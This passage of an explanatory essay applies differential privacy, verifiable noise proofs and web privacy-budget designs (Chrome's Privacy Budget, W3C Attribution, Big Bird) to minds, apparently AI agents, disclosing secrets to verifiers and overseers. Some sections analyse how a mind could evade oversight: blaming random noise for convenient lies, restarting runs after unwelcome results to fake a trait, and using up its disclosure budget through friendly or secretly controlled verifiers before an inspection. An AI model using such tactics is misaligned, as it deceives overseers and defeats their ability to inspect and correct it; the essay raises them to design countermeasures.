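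Adding up the privacy losses allowed for each answer gives a valid limit for both filters and odometers. Putting the losses the verifier chose into the advanced formula does not always give a valid limit, because the verifier may have based those choices on earlier answers. Rogers and colleagues found a valid filter that was less efficient by a constant factor. They also proved that an odometer must sometimes report a slightly higher loss than a filter needs to allow for.

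Whitehouse and colleagues removed almost all of the filter's disadvantage. Let *S* be the sum of the squares of all the costs, including that of the next question. Their filter allows the question if

√(2*S* ln(1/δ)) + *S*/2

is within the budget. With a budget of 5.76 and a failure probability of one in a million, *S* can be at most about 1. The verifier can ask 100 questions at ε = 0.1. Or it can ask 50, look at the answers, and then spend 0.7 on a single question that the mind will answer truthfully 67% of the time.

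A filter of this kind decides only from the earlier answers and how much of the privacy budget each question would use, so its refusals are simulatable. *Actual Knowledge Gain as Privacy Loss in Local Privacy Accounting* (2023) studies filters that protect a single object, which is closer to the case of one mind. The paper explicitly allows the questioner to test beforehand whether the filter would accept a question.

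The remaining inefficiency comes from describing each answer's privacy loss by one number. A full probability distribution of the possible losses is more accurate and might allow more questions on the same budget. But Regehr, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues*, prove that a filter based on these distributions can exceed its budget. This can happen when two questions carry different kinds of risk and neither is worse in every respect, because the verifier can choose between them after seeing the earlier answers. For the usual guarantee with ε and δ, the excess is at most a factor that grows slowly with the number of rounds and the strictness of the budget. A filter that simply adds up ε does not exceed its budget in this way.

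### Paying only for unusual answers

A mind can answer many more questions if the verifier only wants to know when something is unusual. Suppose it has 10,000 dispositions, and the verifier asks 1,000 counting questions of the form "Do more than 500 of the dispositions in this group hold?" Dwork and Roth describe a method called the sparse vector technique:

1. The mind adds noise to the threshold of 500 and keeps the result secret.
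2. For each question, it adds fresh noise to the true count and compares this with the noisy threshold.
3. It answers "below" or "above", and stops after the first "above".

The whole series uses a single ε of the privacy budget, however many times the answer is "below". To continue after an "above", the mind must start again with a new noisy threshold and use another ε.

At ε = 1, there is at least a 95% chance that all 1,000 answers are correct wherever the count is more than 85 away from the threshold, provided that every count before the last is well below the threshold. If the mind instead published all 1,000 counts on the same privacy budget, the average error would be 1,000 by simple addition, or about 170 by advanced composition with a failure probability of one in a million. An error of 85 may be acceptable when the threshold is 500, but the method cannot usefully answer a question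 about one trait, because the count is either 0 or 1.

### Repeating a question

A verifier can easily remove the noise if the mind draws it afresh for every answer. At ε = 1, a verifier who asks the same yes/no question 21 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time. Composition accounts for this by adding the ε of each answer, for a total of 21, but a mind that looked only at the ε of each answer would think it was well protected.

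*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) gives another example, using the original coin method. If someone answers "yes" 75 times out of 100, the 25 "no" answers cancel 25 of the "yes" answers. Each of the other 50 triples the odds that the true answer is "yes", so together they multiply those odds by 3⁵⁰.

The remedy, which Diffix also used, is to repeat the same noise. If the mind stores its noisy answer and reuses it, a verifier who asks a thousand times learns only that answer, which at ε = 1 still has a 27% chance of being false. The mind can also save some of its privacy budget when questions are similar. Dwork and Roth suggest that if someone asks how many people have a trait, and then how many people other than Mr X have it, the system could reply that the earlier noisy answer is close enough.

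RAPPOR, a system that Google used in its Chrome browser to collect statistics from users who had agreed to share them, stores noisy answers in this way. One purpose was to find out how often unwanted software had changed users' settings. For a single yes/no fact, it works as follows:

1. The browser makes a noisy copy of the true answer and stores it permanently. With a typical setting, the copy is correct 75% of the time.
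2. For each report, it adds more noise to the stored copy. For example, it might report "yes" 75% of the time if the copy is "yes" and 50% of the time if the copy is "no".

Someone who collects enough reports can work out the stored copy but not whether it is true. The second layer of noise makes users harder to track. Without it, a browser would always give the same stored answers, and a long series of them could identify it. A mind with stored answers to 40 questions would have the same problem, because verifiers could match its answers across conversations it wanted to keep separate.

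Storing a noisy answer and reusing it works less well if the truth changes. Erlingsson and colleagues give the extreme example of people who report their age in days every day. The true value changes daily, so each report gets new noise, but the values are so closely related that the reports eventually reveal the age.

Even a single change of intention can be detected. Suppose a mind stores one noisy answer to use while it intends to keep an agreement and another to use if that intention ends. At ε = 1 the two stored answers differ 61% of the time. If they differ and the mind reports them without a second layer of noise, its answer changes on the day its intention does. The verifier then knows for certain that something has changed, but has only 88% confidence in which direction.

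This protection also has a drawback for the mind. If the mind's stored answer is false, it will give that answer every time, and asking again will never correct the mistake.

### What should the budget protect?

For a database of people, the protected item is usually one person's record. When the whole database is one mind, the item could be a single memory, a trait or the entire mind. Dwork and Roth describe a similar choice for a film recommendation system. The system could hide whether a user watched a particular film without hiding that the user loves westerns, or it could hide the user's entire viewing history.

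Protecting single memories gives little protection to a fact that appears in many of them. If 50 memories record the same secret meeting, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 for each memory weakens to ε = 5 for all of them together. An observer's odds that the meeting took place could then change by a factor of almost 150.

Protecting single traits fails in a similar way when the traits are related. Suppose 100 of a mind's possible traits depend on whether it is loyal to one employer, so it has either all of them or none. The mind reveals how many it has, with enough noise added to protect each trait at ε = 0.1. The noise has an average size of 10, while the true count is either 0 or 100. A verifier can correctly tell whether the mind is loyal 99.7% of the time by checking whether the noisy count is above 50.

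The same noisy count can still reveal the underlying loyalty when the dispositions are less closely connected. Suppose each agrees with the loyalty only 67% of the time, and otherwise they vary independently. Any two then have a correlation of 0.12, the average strength that Park and colleagues found among Americans' survey answers. The true count is usually near 67 or 33, and the noisy count identifies the loyalty about 90% of the time.

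This does not break the guarantee, because differential privacy limits only what an answer reveals through the protected item itself. It does not count anything the verifier could have inferred without that item. Abowd and colleagues applied this standard to the census, and it makes sense when the other records belong to other people. But a mind's other 99 dispositions belong to the same mind, so whatever they reveal about the hundredth is still a disclosure about that mind.

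### Assumptions about how the contents are connected

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala proved that this difficulty has no general solution. Under their "no free lunch" theorem, summarised in Machanavajjhala's lecture slides *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy* (2012), nobody can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the adversary already knows.

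An answer that was safe against every possible verifier would have to be useless. Roughly, this is because a useful answer must help the verifier distinguish between at least two possible minds. A verifier that already knows it is dealing with one of those two, and that they differ in some secret, can use the answer to learn about the secret.

Kifer and Machanavajjhala also proposed a framework called Pufferfish, which makes the assumptions explicit. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (2016) describes its three parts:

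- a set of secrets, which are facts that someone might want to hide
- pairs of secrets that an adversary must not be able to tell apart
- a set of plausible probability distributions for the data, which represent what an adversary might believe about how the contents are connected

The guarantee is that, under each of these distributions, the probability of any output differs by at most a factor of e^ε between the two secrets in a pair. *Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) shows that ordinary differential privacy is a special case where each pair is two databases that differ in one entry.

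The usual alternative, according to *Making Sense of Private Advertising* (2025), is to treat a correlated group as a single entry. Pufferfish can require less noise because it doesn't treat the group's members as completely correlated. In the example with 100 loosely connected dispositions, suppose the mind wants to protect its underlying loyalty at ε = 1. If it treats all 100 as one entry, the count could change by 100, so the noise must have an average size of 100. If it instead assumes that each disposition agrees with the loyalty 67% of the time, the average size can be about 35.

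*Privacy Preserving Reinforcement Learning for Population Processes* (2024) describes it as an advantage that Pufferfish makes explicit what privacy means and how the process that generates the data affects it. But someone has to supply the distributions, and nobody has a reliable model of how the contents of a mind are connected. If the dispositions in the example agreed with the loyalty more often than the mind assumed, noise of 35 would be too little. A limit on the guessing chance has the same weakness, because the mind also has to model what the verifier knows.

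### Protecting the whole mind

A mind could avoid this modelling by protecting its entire contents as one item. For any two possible minds, the probabilities of giving the same series of answers could then differ by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the total privacy budget. With a budget of 1, the answers could make any guess about the mind at most about 2.7 times as likely to succeed, however the mind's contents were connected.

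This leaves very little room for useful answers. When the protected item is the whole mind, every question draws on the same budget, whereas questions about separate protected items could each use the full budget. With a budget of 1, a single yes/no answer can be 73% accurate, but a hundred answers can be only about 50.5% accurate each. Counts are no more useful, because two minds may differ in all 100 dispositions, so the noise in a count needs an average size of 100.

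A compromise would be to protect groups of related contents, such as everything connected with one client. This works only to the extent that the groups are separate, and the survey evidence suggests that many weak connections would link them.

### Proving that the noise was honest

Noise creates another problem for a verifier because a mind could give a convenient false answer and blame chance. Biswas and Cormode (2022), in *Verifiable Differential Privacy*, call randomness a possible "smokescreen" for such cheating. The mind can't clear itself by revealing the noise, because anyone could then subtract it and find the true answer.

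A sound proof can still help if it shows that the mind followed the agreed random procedure on its committed state, rather than that the answer is true. The procedure can produce a false answer, so the mind can give one without cheating, but it still cannot lie at will.

When an answer is randomized, the verifier needs evidence that the mind did not choose the random numbers, as well as a proof that the computation was correct. *VDDP* (2025) points out that a random procedure can have many valid outputs for the same input. In randomized response, both "yes" and "no" are always possible, so a proof that the answer is a possible output would rule out neither.

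*Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (2026) uses random numbers from both sides to achieve this for a single client that reports to a server. For a yes/no question at ε = 1, a simple version could work as follows:

1. The mind commits to its true answer and to a secret random number from 0 to 999.
2. The verifier replies with its own random number from 0 to 999.
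3. The mind adds the two numbers and subtracts 1,000 if the sum is 1,000 or more. If the result is below 731, it gives its true answer. Otherwise, it gives the opposite.
4. It proves in zero knowledge that it followed these steps, without revealing its number or its true answer.

The mind commits to its number before seeing the verifier's, so it cannot choose the result, and because the verifier never sees the mind's number, it cannot tell whether the answer is true.

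Biswas and Cormode use a similar idea for counts. The party that holds the data commits to a series of secret coin tosses and proves that each is either 0 or 1. The two sides then toss public coins together, and each public coin determines whether to reverse the matching secret one. The sum of the results is the noise added to the count. The formula they use gives about 1,450 coins for ε = 1 and a failure probability of one in a million. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 19, so the method suits counts over large collections better than counts of a few traits.

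They also prove that such a system must assume some limit on computing power. If both sides could compute without limit, the system could not protect the data from the verifier and also prevent the prover from cheating.

The closest example to a proof about one individual is in *Towards Verifiable Differentially-Private Polling*, where Munilla Garrido, Babel and Sedlmeir (2022) explain how someone could give a noisy answer about their age and prove that they had correctly added the noise to the age on a digitally signed identity card. They report that the method performs well enough for practical use. For a mind, a commitment to its state would replace the card, which would bring all the difficulties of showing that the committed state is the one that acts.

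A mind could also misuse interruptions. Suppose it lacks a trait but wants to appear to have it. At ε = 1, the mind gets the answer it wants in 27% of honest runs. If it can blame a computer fault after every unwelcome result and restart with new numbers, its chance of getting that answer rises to 79% within five attempts. The verifier therefore has to require the original numbers or treat an unfinished run as evidence against the mind.

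### Can a noisy answer support trust?

Noise works well for questions about many minds. If 10,000 minds used the coin method to say whether they had a trait, the noise would usually change the estimated share by less than one percentage point, because most of the errors would cancel out. But a verifier deciding whether to trust one mind has no other answers to average with.

Suppose a verifier initially gives a mind a 90% chance of being trustworthy, and that both sides accept a test of this. The mind gives one noisy answer, with a proof that it drew the noise honestly:

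| ε | Confidence after "yes" | Confidence after "no" | Trustworthy minds that answer "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.9% | 89.1% | 47.5% |
| 1 | 96.1% | 76.8% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 99.4% | 30.9% | 4.7% |
| 4.6 | 99.9% | 8.3% | 1% |
| Exact proof | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The answer is useful only if it could change the verifier's decision. At ε = 1, a verifier who needs to be 95% sure before signing a contract would sign after a "yes" but not after a "no". One who needs to be 99% sure would refuse after either answer, and a "yes" would change that decision only if ε were at least 2.4.

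The verifier cannot get around this by analyzing the answers differently. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, interpret differential privacy as a limit on how well any test can distinguish two possibilities. Suppose the total ε for trustworthiness is 1, and the verifier wants a rule that wrongly rejects only 5% of trustworthy minds. An untrustworthy mind can be at most 2.72 times as likely to be rejected, so the rule rejects at most 13.6% of untrustworthy minds and accepts the rest.

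Census researchers mostly need averages, while people mostly want to hide facts about individuals, so noise can hide those facts and still preserve the averages. But a verifier deciding whether to trust one mind may need the fact that the budget protects. Dwork and Roth note a similar conflict in databases, where the person entitled to the answers is also the one who might misuse them.

A mind that is willing to reveal only whether it is trustworthy could prove that fact exactly and add noise only to its answers to other questions. The privacy budget would then protect only differences between minds that give the same noise-free proof. It would not cover what the proof implies, such as that a mind proven loyal to one client is unlikely to be negotiating secretly with that client's competitor.

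## Who keeps the account when there are many verifiers and many copies?

A disclosure budget works only if every answer counts against it, whichever verifier receives the answer. If a mind gives each verifier a separate allowance, the verifiers can get around the limits by sharing what they learn. Suppose the lowest price a seller will accept is one of 1,024 equally likely values, and the seller will reveal only one bit to each buyer. Ten buyers can each ask for a different binary digit of the price, then combine their answers to learn the price exactly.

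The buyers can combine the digits only if they know that the same seller gave all ten answers. Cryptographers can make proofs unlinkable, which means that nobody can tell from two proofs whether they came from the same source. Google's *Private Proof API*, a design for web browsers, does this for companies that detect fraud. Spammers often delete a browser's stored data to look like new visitors, so these companies want to know whether they first saw a browser long ago:

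1. When the company first sees a browser, it signs the current time, and the browser stores the signed time.
2. When the browser later visits a site that uses the company's service, the company names a cutoff, such as a month ago.
3. The browser proves in zero knowledge that it holds a signed time from before the cutoff.

The browser adds fresh randomness to each proof, so two proofs from one browser look as unrelated as proofs from two strangers.

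The company could still identify browsers if it could vary other parts of the process. It could sign each browser's time with a different key, then test a proof against every key until one worked. Google's design therefore requires browsers to check that they all see the same key. The company could also ask for many proofs during one visit and change the cutoff each time. If each proof halved the remaining range, the company would need only 25 to find the exact second within a year when it first saw the browser, so the browser has to limit how many proofs it gives.

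### When the statements identify the mind

Even unlinkable proofs do not help if the statements they prove single out the mind. Websites already recognise browsers by combining ordinary facts such as language, screen size and installed fonts, a practice called fingerprinting. *Technical Comments on Privacy Budget* (Rescorla, 2021) cites common estimates that these facts provide 18 to 20 bits of identifying information, and a study of more than two million users in which 33.6% had a unique combination. Twenty bits would divide four billion users into groups of about 4,000 if the combinations were evenly spread. But if only one member of a group is interested in cars, two car magazines that see the same fingerprint have probably seen the same person.

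Two verifiers who have asked a mind the same 20 or so unrelated questions could compare answers to recognize it, and then combine everything else they know about it. A mind with a very rare trait could link two conversations by proving that trait in both.

A mind often has to identify itself anyway, because a partner signing a contract needs to know who is bound by it. On the web, many organisations can already recognise the same person on different sites. The World Wide Web Consortium's draft standard *Attribution Level 1* (2026) lists login providers and sites that collect email addresses or phone numbers as examples. Unlinkable proofs are therefore useful for brief encounters with strangers, but a mind that deals repeatedly with known partners should assume that they can pool its answers.

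### Chrome's Privacy Budget

In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Budget, a plan to limit fingerprinting in its Chrome browser. Chrome would estimate how many bits each identifying fact revealed and add up the bits each website had read. Once a site reached a cap, Chrome would respond to further requests with an error or with a vague or standard answer.

Rescorla of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, objected that Chrome could not just add up the facts, because many are correlated. A screen's width largely predicts its height, so adding both counts much of the same information twice. To get the total right, Chrome would need to know how often every combination of facts occurs. A table of those frequencies would be enormous, and Google would have to fingerprint its own users to compile it.

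The cap would also have to be low. Rescorla suggests that about 24 bits would leave each user in a group of at least 256, if users were evenly spread. But browsers automatically send some facts with every request, and Chrome would have to assume that sites use them. Rescorla's paper gives estimates for seven such facts that add up to 25.7 bits, so if Chrome simply added them, a site would be over the cap before it had asked for anything.

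Sites would then break unpredictably. The first requests would get true answers and later ones would not, so a video call might fail because an advertisement on the same page had used up the allowance. The result could even depend on which script loaded first. If Chrome deducted more for rare answers, a site might work for most people and fail for those with unusual devices. Similarly, if a mind's allowance were counted in bits, an unusual mind would use it up sooner.

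A tracker could also use the spent budget as an identifier. Suppose a browser has 40 facts worth one bit each and a cap of 10 bits. On the first visit, the tracker reads 10 facts chosen at random. On later visits, it asks for all 40, and only requests for the original 10 succeed. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 facts from 40, so the pattern of successes provides almost 30 bits on top of the 10 bits in the answers. Rescorla notes that hiding the failures would make this harder, but some information would still leak.

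A mind with one shared account could have the same weakness. If it keeps repeating old answers but refuses new ones once the budget is gone, the first verifier to use up the budget can choose which questions the mind will still answer. The verifier could later recognise the mind by that pattern, even from unlinkable proofs.

Snyder and Livshits, in *Brave, Fingerprinting, and Privacy Budgets*, had already raised some of these objections and asked who should share a budget. If each web address has its own budget, a tracker can cheaply register ten addresses and do a tenth of the fingerprinting from each. If everything on a page shares one budget, an embedded advertisement can exhaust it and break the page. They saw no good option in between. The Privacy Budget proposal is no longer active.

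### Separate budgets can fail without pooling

W3C's Attribution draft has the narrower purpose of helping advertisers learn which advertisements lead to purchases. Advertisers usually find this out by tracking people across websites. Under the draft, the browser instead records the advertisements a person sees and sends the shop an encrypted report when the person buys something. An aggregation service adds up the reports from many people and gives the shop only noisy totals.

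The browser keeps a differential privacy budget for each shop and each week. Following the method of an earlier system called Cookie Monster, it deducts from a week's budget only if it showed a relevant advertisement that week. Because the deductions depend on the user's browsing history, which is private, the remaining budget is private too. The shop therefore always receives a valid report, but its contents are blank if the budget has run out.

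These separate budgets fail if the shops collude. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that they can also fail when each shop chooses its questions using only its own results. This can happen in two ways.

First, the answers one shop receives can change the data that another shop later asks about. A news site might show an advertisement for shoes or for hats, depending on bids that both shops based on earlier reports. The proof constructs a case in which the results given to *n* shops leave traces in the data that one more shop then reads. The last shop's privacy loss exceeds its own limit by an amount proportional to *n*.

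The same could happen to a mind. Suppose 21 partners each ask a mind whether it has a certain trait, and it gives each a separate noisy answer at ε = 1. Each partner signs a contract if the answer is "yes" and declines otherwise. About 15 will sign if the mind has the trait, and about six if it does not. A newcomer who sees how many signed learns as much as if it had asked the mind 21 times, even though no partner has disclosed an answer.

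The second failure occurs when a system adds a shared limit on top of the separate ones, which is a common precaution against collusion. Suppose many verifiers each ask a mind whether it is negotiating with a rival, using little privacy budget, and ask follow-up questions that use much more only if the answer suggests that it is. The shared budget is then more likely to run out if the negotiations are real, so a newcomer whose first question is refused learns something about them without receiving an answer. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that this excess loss also grows in proportion to the number of other verifiers. If each verifier has a separate limit of ε = 1, their proof applies with at least 18 others. It also covers Attribution, where a shop cannot directly see that its report is blank.

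A single budget for all verifiers avoids these gaps because it covers everything they learn together. Tholoniat and colleagues prove that such a budget gives a sound guarantee, and recommend basing Attribution's privacy on it. But W3C points out that many sites have to share this budget, so it must be much larger than any one site's, which makes its guarantee too weak to be meaningful alone. In its draft, W3C therefore still treats the separate budgets as the main protection, though it acknowledges that neither of the assumptions behind them can hold in practice.

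How much this matters is in dispute. The W3C's Technical Architecture Group raised the unmet assumptions as a concern in a review recorded in W3C TAG's *WG New Spec* (2026). Martin Thomson, an editor of the draft and a co-author of Big Bird, replied that the gaps are narrow and somewhat theoretical. He said the information that passes between sites is general, such as that people who see a certain advertisement tend to buy the green version of a product. A blank report also looks like any other, so he could not identify any concrete harm from the shared limit.

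Neither reply would reassure a mind. Its verifiers are asking about one individual, so any information they share is about that individual. They would also notice if the mind refused to give a sound proof, whereas a blank report can be hidden in a total.

### How fake verifiers can exhaust a shared budget

Anyone who can spend from a shared budget can also use it up. Suppose a browser has a total weekly budget of 8 and lets each site spend 1. A malicious page could automatically redirect a visitor through eight fake shops that each request a report. That one visit would exhaust the budget, and real shops would receive blank reports for the rest of the week.

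Simple limits do not solve this. Most requests in Attribution cost nothing, because no relevant advertisement exists, so a cap on requests would block honest shops that had used little or no budget. A cap on spending per hour would not stop an attacker who spent slowly. Big Bird instead relies on the fact that honest measurement requires a person to do two things: see an advertisement on one site and later act on another. It sets three limits:

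- how much of the total budget the advertisements on any one site can use
- how much any one shop can use
- how many new sites can start drawing on the budget after a single user action, such as a click (normally two or three)

An attacker then needs many real actions from real people, which are much harder to obtain than web addresses.

Tholoniat and colleagues tested this on 30 days of records from the advertising company Criteo, from which they reconstructed 1.4 million devices. They simulated an attacker with 25 fake sites and the traffic of the ten busiest real ones. One version of the attacker chose fake sites at random. The other always knew exactly how much of each limit remained on every device. The table shows the median error in honest advertisers' measurements:

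| Design | No attack | Random attacker | All-knowing attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets only | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Shared budget, no further limits | 5.2% | about 48% | about 48% |
| Shared budget with Big Bird's limits | 5.2% | 5.4% | 28.6% |

The limits almost completely stopped the random attacker but only partly stopped the all-knowing one. Allowing only one new site per action kept the median error to 10% or less against both. Adding fake sites beyond the first ten barely helped the all-knowing attacker. It was considerably less effective when the real sites were less popular, causing an error of only 10.9% with the sites ranked 41 to 50.

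These figures measure how useful the reports remain, not how private they are. The test gave each day's data a separate total budget of 8, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of almost 3,000. Big Bird also does nothing about fabricated advertisements or purchases, and it does not protect sites that work with the attacker.

The Attribution draft has adopted Big Bird's method of managing budgets and a section on the weakness of separate budgets. The version of 10 September 2026 is still a working draft, which does not imply W3C's endorsement. According to Tholoniat and colleagues, it has reached wide review. W3C TAG records that several people spoke against it in the Privacy Working Group in July. Some objected to standardising an industry practice that they thought did not benefit users.

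A rival could use the same attack on a mind by sending it questions through shell companies. The mind could accept questions only from parties that had paid a deposit or made a binding offer, so that each request had a real financial cost. It would also have to decide whether to publish its remaining budget in a public log. Verifiers could then predict refusals, so the refusals would reveal nothing new, but the log would also give an attacker the knowledge that made the all-knowing attacker so much more damaging.

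Attribution renews its budget every week, and each week's budget covers only the advertisements recorded in that week. This would not suit a mind's lasting traits. If a mind's loyalties stayed the same all year, a weekly allowance of ε = 1 would add up to ε = 52 for those same loyalties.

### Limiting the number of verifiers

A mind could instead accept questions from only a few verifiers. In the discussion of the Private Proof API, each company can store only one signed time in a browser, but someone who controlled 32 sites could store times from a different combination of them for each user. By asking for a proof from each site, they could read back a 32-bit number, enough to distinguish four billion people. Thomson (2025), giving the Technical Architecture Group's feedback, warned that without a limit on the number of companies, the design is essentially a fingerprinting tool.

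Google's team proposed such a limit. W3C TAG's notes on the proposal, *Private Proof API* (2025), accept that the limit works but point to a "centralizing incumbency advantage". A company can vouch for a browser's age only from the date it first saw that browser. If a website can use only a few companies, it will choose those that have operated longest and seen the most people, so a new company will struggle to compete.

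Google suggested that companies could form groups, so that a browser could prove that some member had seen it before without showing which one. This would let newer members benefit from older members' records. But each added member would make the proofs slower, which would encourage groups to stay small. One careless member could also undermine trust in the rest. Thomson thought the idea impractical as described but worth exploring. Google archived the proposal in November 2025 without approving it for release in Chrome.

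If a mind had only enough disclosure budget to answer five verifiers, it would probably choose well-known ones whose conclusions others accept. Everyone else would then depend on those five, who could charge high prices or favour their own clients. The mind might avoid this by publishing a few standard proofs for everyone. If its account already assumes that all verifiers share their answers, repeating an identical answer adds nothing to the total. But a new partner with an unusual concern would still have to persuade the mind to use some of its budget on it.

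### One account for many copies

Copies create the same problem on the seller's side. The ten buyers can learn the seller's price whether they all question one seller or each question a different copy. If they question different copies, each copy reveals only one bit, and its own records show nothing wrong.

W3C gives each browser installation its own budget and does not require installations to coordinate, so a person with a phone and a laptop has two budgets. Those devices will at least have recorded different advertisements, but copies of a mind start with identical contents, so their answers about those contents should draw on one account. Any design for such an account is an inference from systems like W3C's, because nobody has had to run one for minds.

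The most direct solution is a shared ledger that each copy must update before it answers. The copies can then use their shared disclosure budget where it is most useful, but a copy that loses its connection cannot answer, and whoever runs the ledger may see every question. The ledger must be stored outside the copies' saved states. Otherwise, someone could restore a copy from before its last answer and recover budget that had already been used.

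The mind could also divide its budget before copying itself. If 100 copies share a total of ε = 1 equally, they never need to communicate, but each can use only 0.01. A yes/no answer at that level is true 50.25% of the time, so it is almost useless. Any copy that makes further copies would have to divide its share again.

A fixed list of permitted statements avoids this difficulty. As long as the copies' secrets stay the same, they all give the same proofs, so questioning a thousand of them reveals no more than questioning one. Copies could also give consistent noisy answers without communicating, if each calculated the noise from a shared secret key and the wording of the question. But a verifier who wants proof that the noise was generated honestly usually supplies a random number, and different numbers would produce different answers, so the verifiers would need to agree on one public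 random number for each question. The copies would still need a budget for new questions, and would have to recognise old questions that had been reworded.

The Private Proof API lets verifiers detect overuse by copies. Google was concerned that fraudsters might copy one trusted browser's signed time to many machines. Each proof therefore includes a number calculated from the browser's secret key, the current period and a counter, and the browser proves that the counter is below a limit. If the limit is 100, all the machines together can produce only 100 different numbers in that period. Any further proof has to repeat a number, which the verifier can detect.

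For minds, verifiers would have to share a list of the numbers they had already received. Copies could avoid accidental repeats by each using a different part of the range. But this method counts proofs and does not measure how much information they reveal. It also detects an extra proof only after a verifier has seen it, and rejecting the proof would not make the verifier forget the statement. The method would help verifiers stop copies from overusing a trusted identity, but it would not reliably protect the copies' secrets.

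### When copies become different

Copies accumulate separate secrets once their experiences differ. Suppose a mind copies itself in March and one of the copies does so again in June. All the copies share memories from before March, but only the two that split in June share memories from March to June. The mind could keep an account for each period and count each answer against the period when the relevant memory formed. An answer about February would then reduce what every copy could say, while an answer about a meeting in July would affect only the copy that attended.

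This works for separate events but not for traits that began before the split and then changed. If two copies of a seller set their prices independently after March, a proof about one price may still reveal something about the other, because both started from the same values. It reveals less as the correlation between the two prices weakens. The shared account should therefore count less disclosure against the other copy as the two diverge, but measuring the correlation requires access to both. Until someone has measured it, it is safest to count each proof in full against both copies.

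Copies might be able to hide that they are related, and a verifier who doesn't know that two sellers are copies has no particular reason to combine their answers. But identical answers to enough unusual questions would reveal the relationship. Even copies that have diverged greatly still partly share an account of what they have disclosed, because their early memories remain common secrets as long as both keep them.

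### Who may spend the budget?

If the total amount a mind can disclose is fixed, every answer to one verifier leaves less for the others. The mind will want to save its disclosures for partners who offer something in return, while an overseer responsible for preventing harm will want answers that the mind has no incentive to give.

The case for letting the mind decide is strongest when its secrets affect only its own interests. If a mind has to reveal its fears or the lowest price it would accept, anyone in authority who learns them can exploit it, and it cannot take a proof back. The danger is greater if the overseer is also the mind's employer or sells information to others. Consent is not enough if the mind cannot safely refuse. Rescorla notes that Google considered exempting websites from the Privacy Budget when users gave certain permissions. An overseer could similarly require a mind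 to agree to exceed its budget to keep running.

The case for letting the overseer keep the account is strongest when the mind could harm others. A limit that the mind controls can hide a plan to break an agreement as well as an embarrassing memory. The mind could also deliberately use up its budget before an inspection by answering hundreds of trivial questions from friends, or from verifiers it secretly controls, and then truthfully report that its rule allows no more answers. Copies make this worse, because any one of them could use up the budget that an inspector needed for all the others.

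One response is to reserve part of the budget for overseers and let nobody else draw on it. Tholoniat and colleagues' second failure arises only when the shared limit is smaller than the sum of the separate limits. If the reserved shares add up to no more than the total, one verifier's use of its share can never cause another to be refused, so refusals do not reveal what others have learned. But unused shares are wasted, and an inspector who finds something suspicious may have no budget left for follow-up questions. For exact proofs, the reserve would have to be a list of statements or a number of bits, because no finite ε covers such proofs.

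Another question is whether a refusal should count against a mind. In Attribution, a person can turn the system off without websites being able to tell, and W3C TAG praised this because it prevents discrimination against people who decline. But an overseer has to be able to tell when a mind opts out, or it cannot protect anyone. Thomson's comments on the Private Proof API point to a possible compromise, which is that some similar systems make a share of valid proofs fail at random, so that websites have to be reasonable to people who cannot supply one.

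Suppose 10% of minds have something to hide and always refuse a certain question. If the others never refuse, every refusal exposes a mind with something to hide. If the rules make the others refuse 20% of the time at random, only about 36% of the minds that refuse have something to hide. This gives a mind with nothing to hide some protection against being punished for one refusal. But if the overseer asks again and each random refusal is independent, 74% of the minds that refuse twice have something to hide. The protection therefore depends on how many times the overseer may ask, so the mind and the overseer would have to settle that number before the first question.
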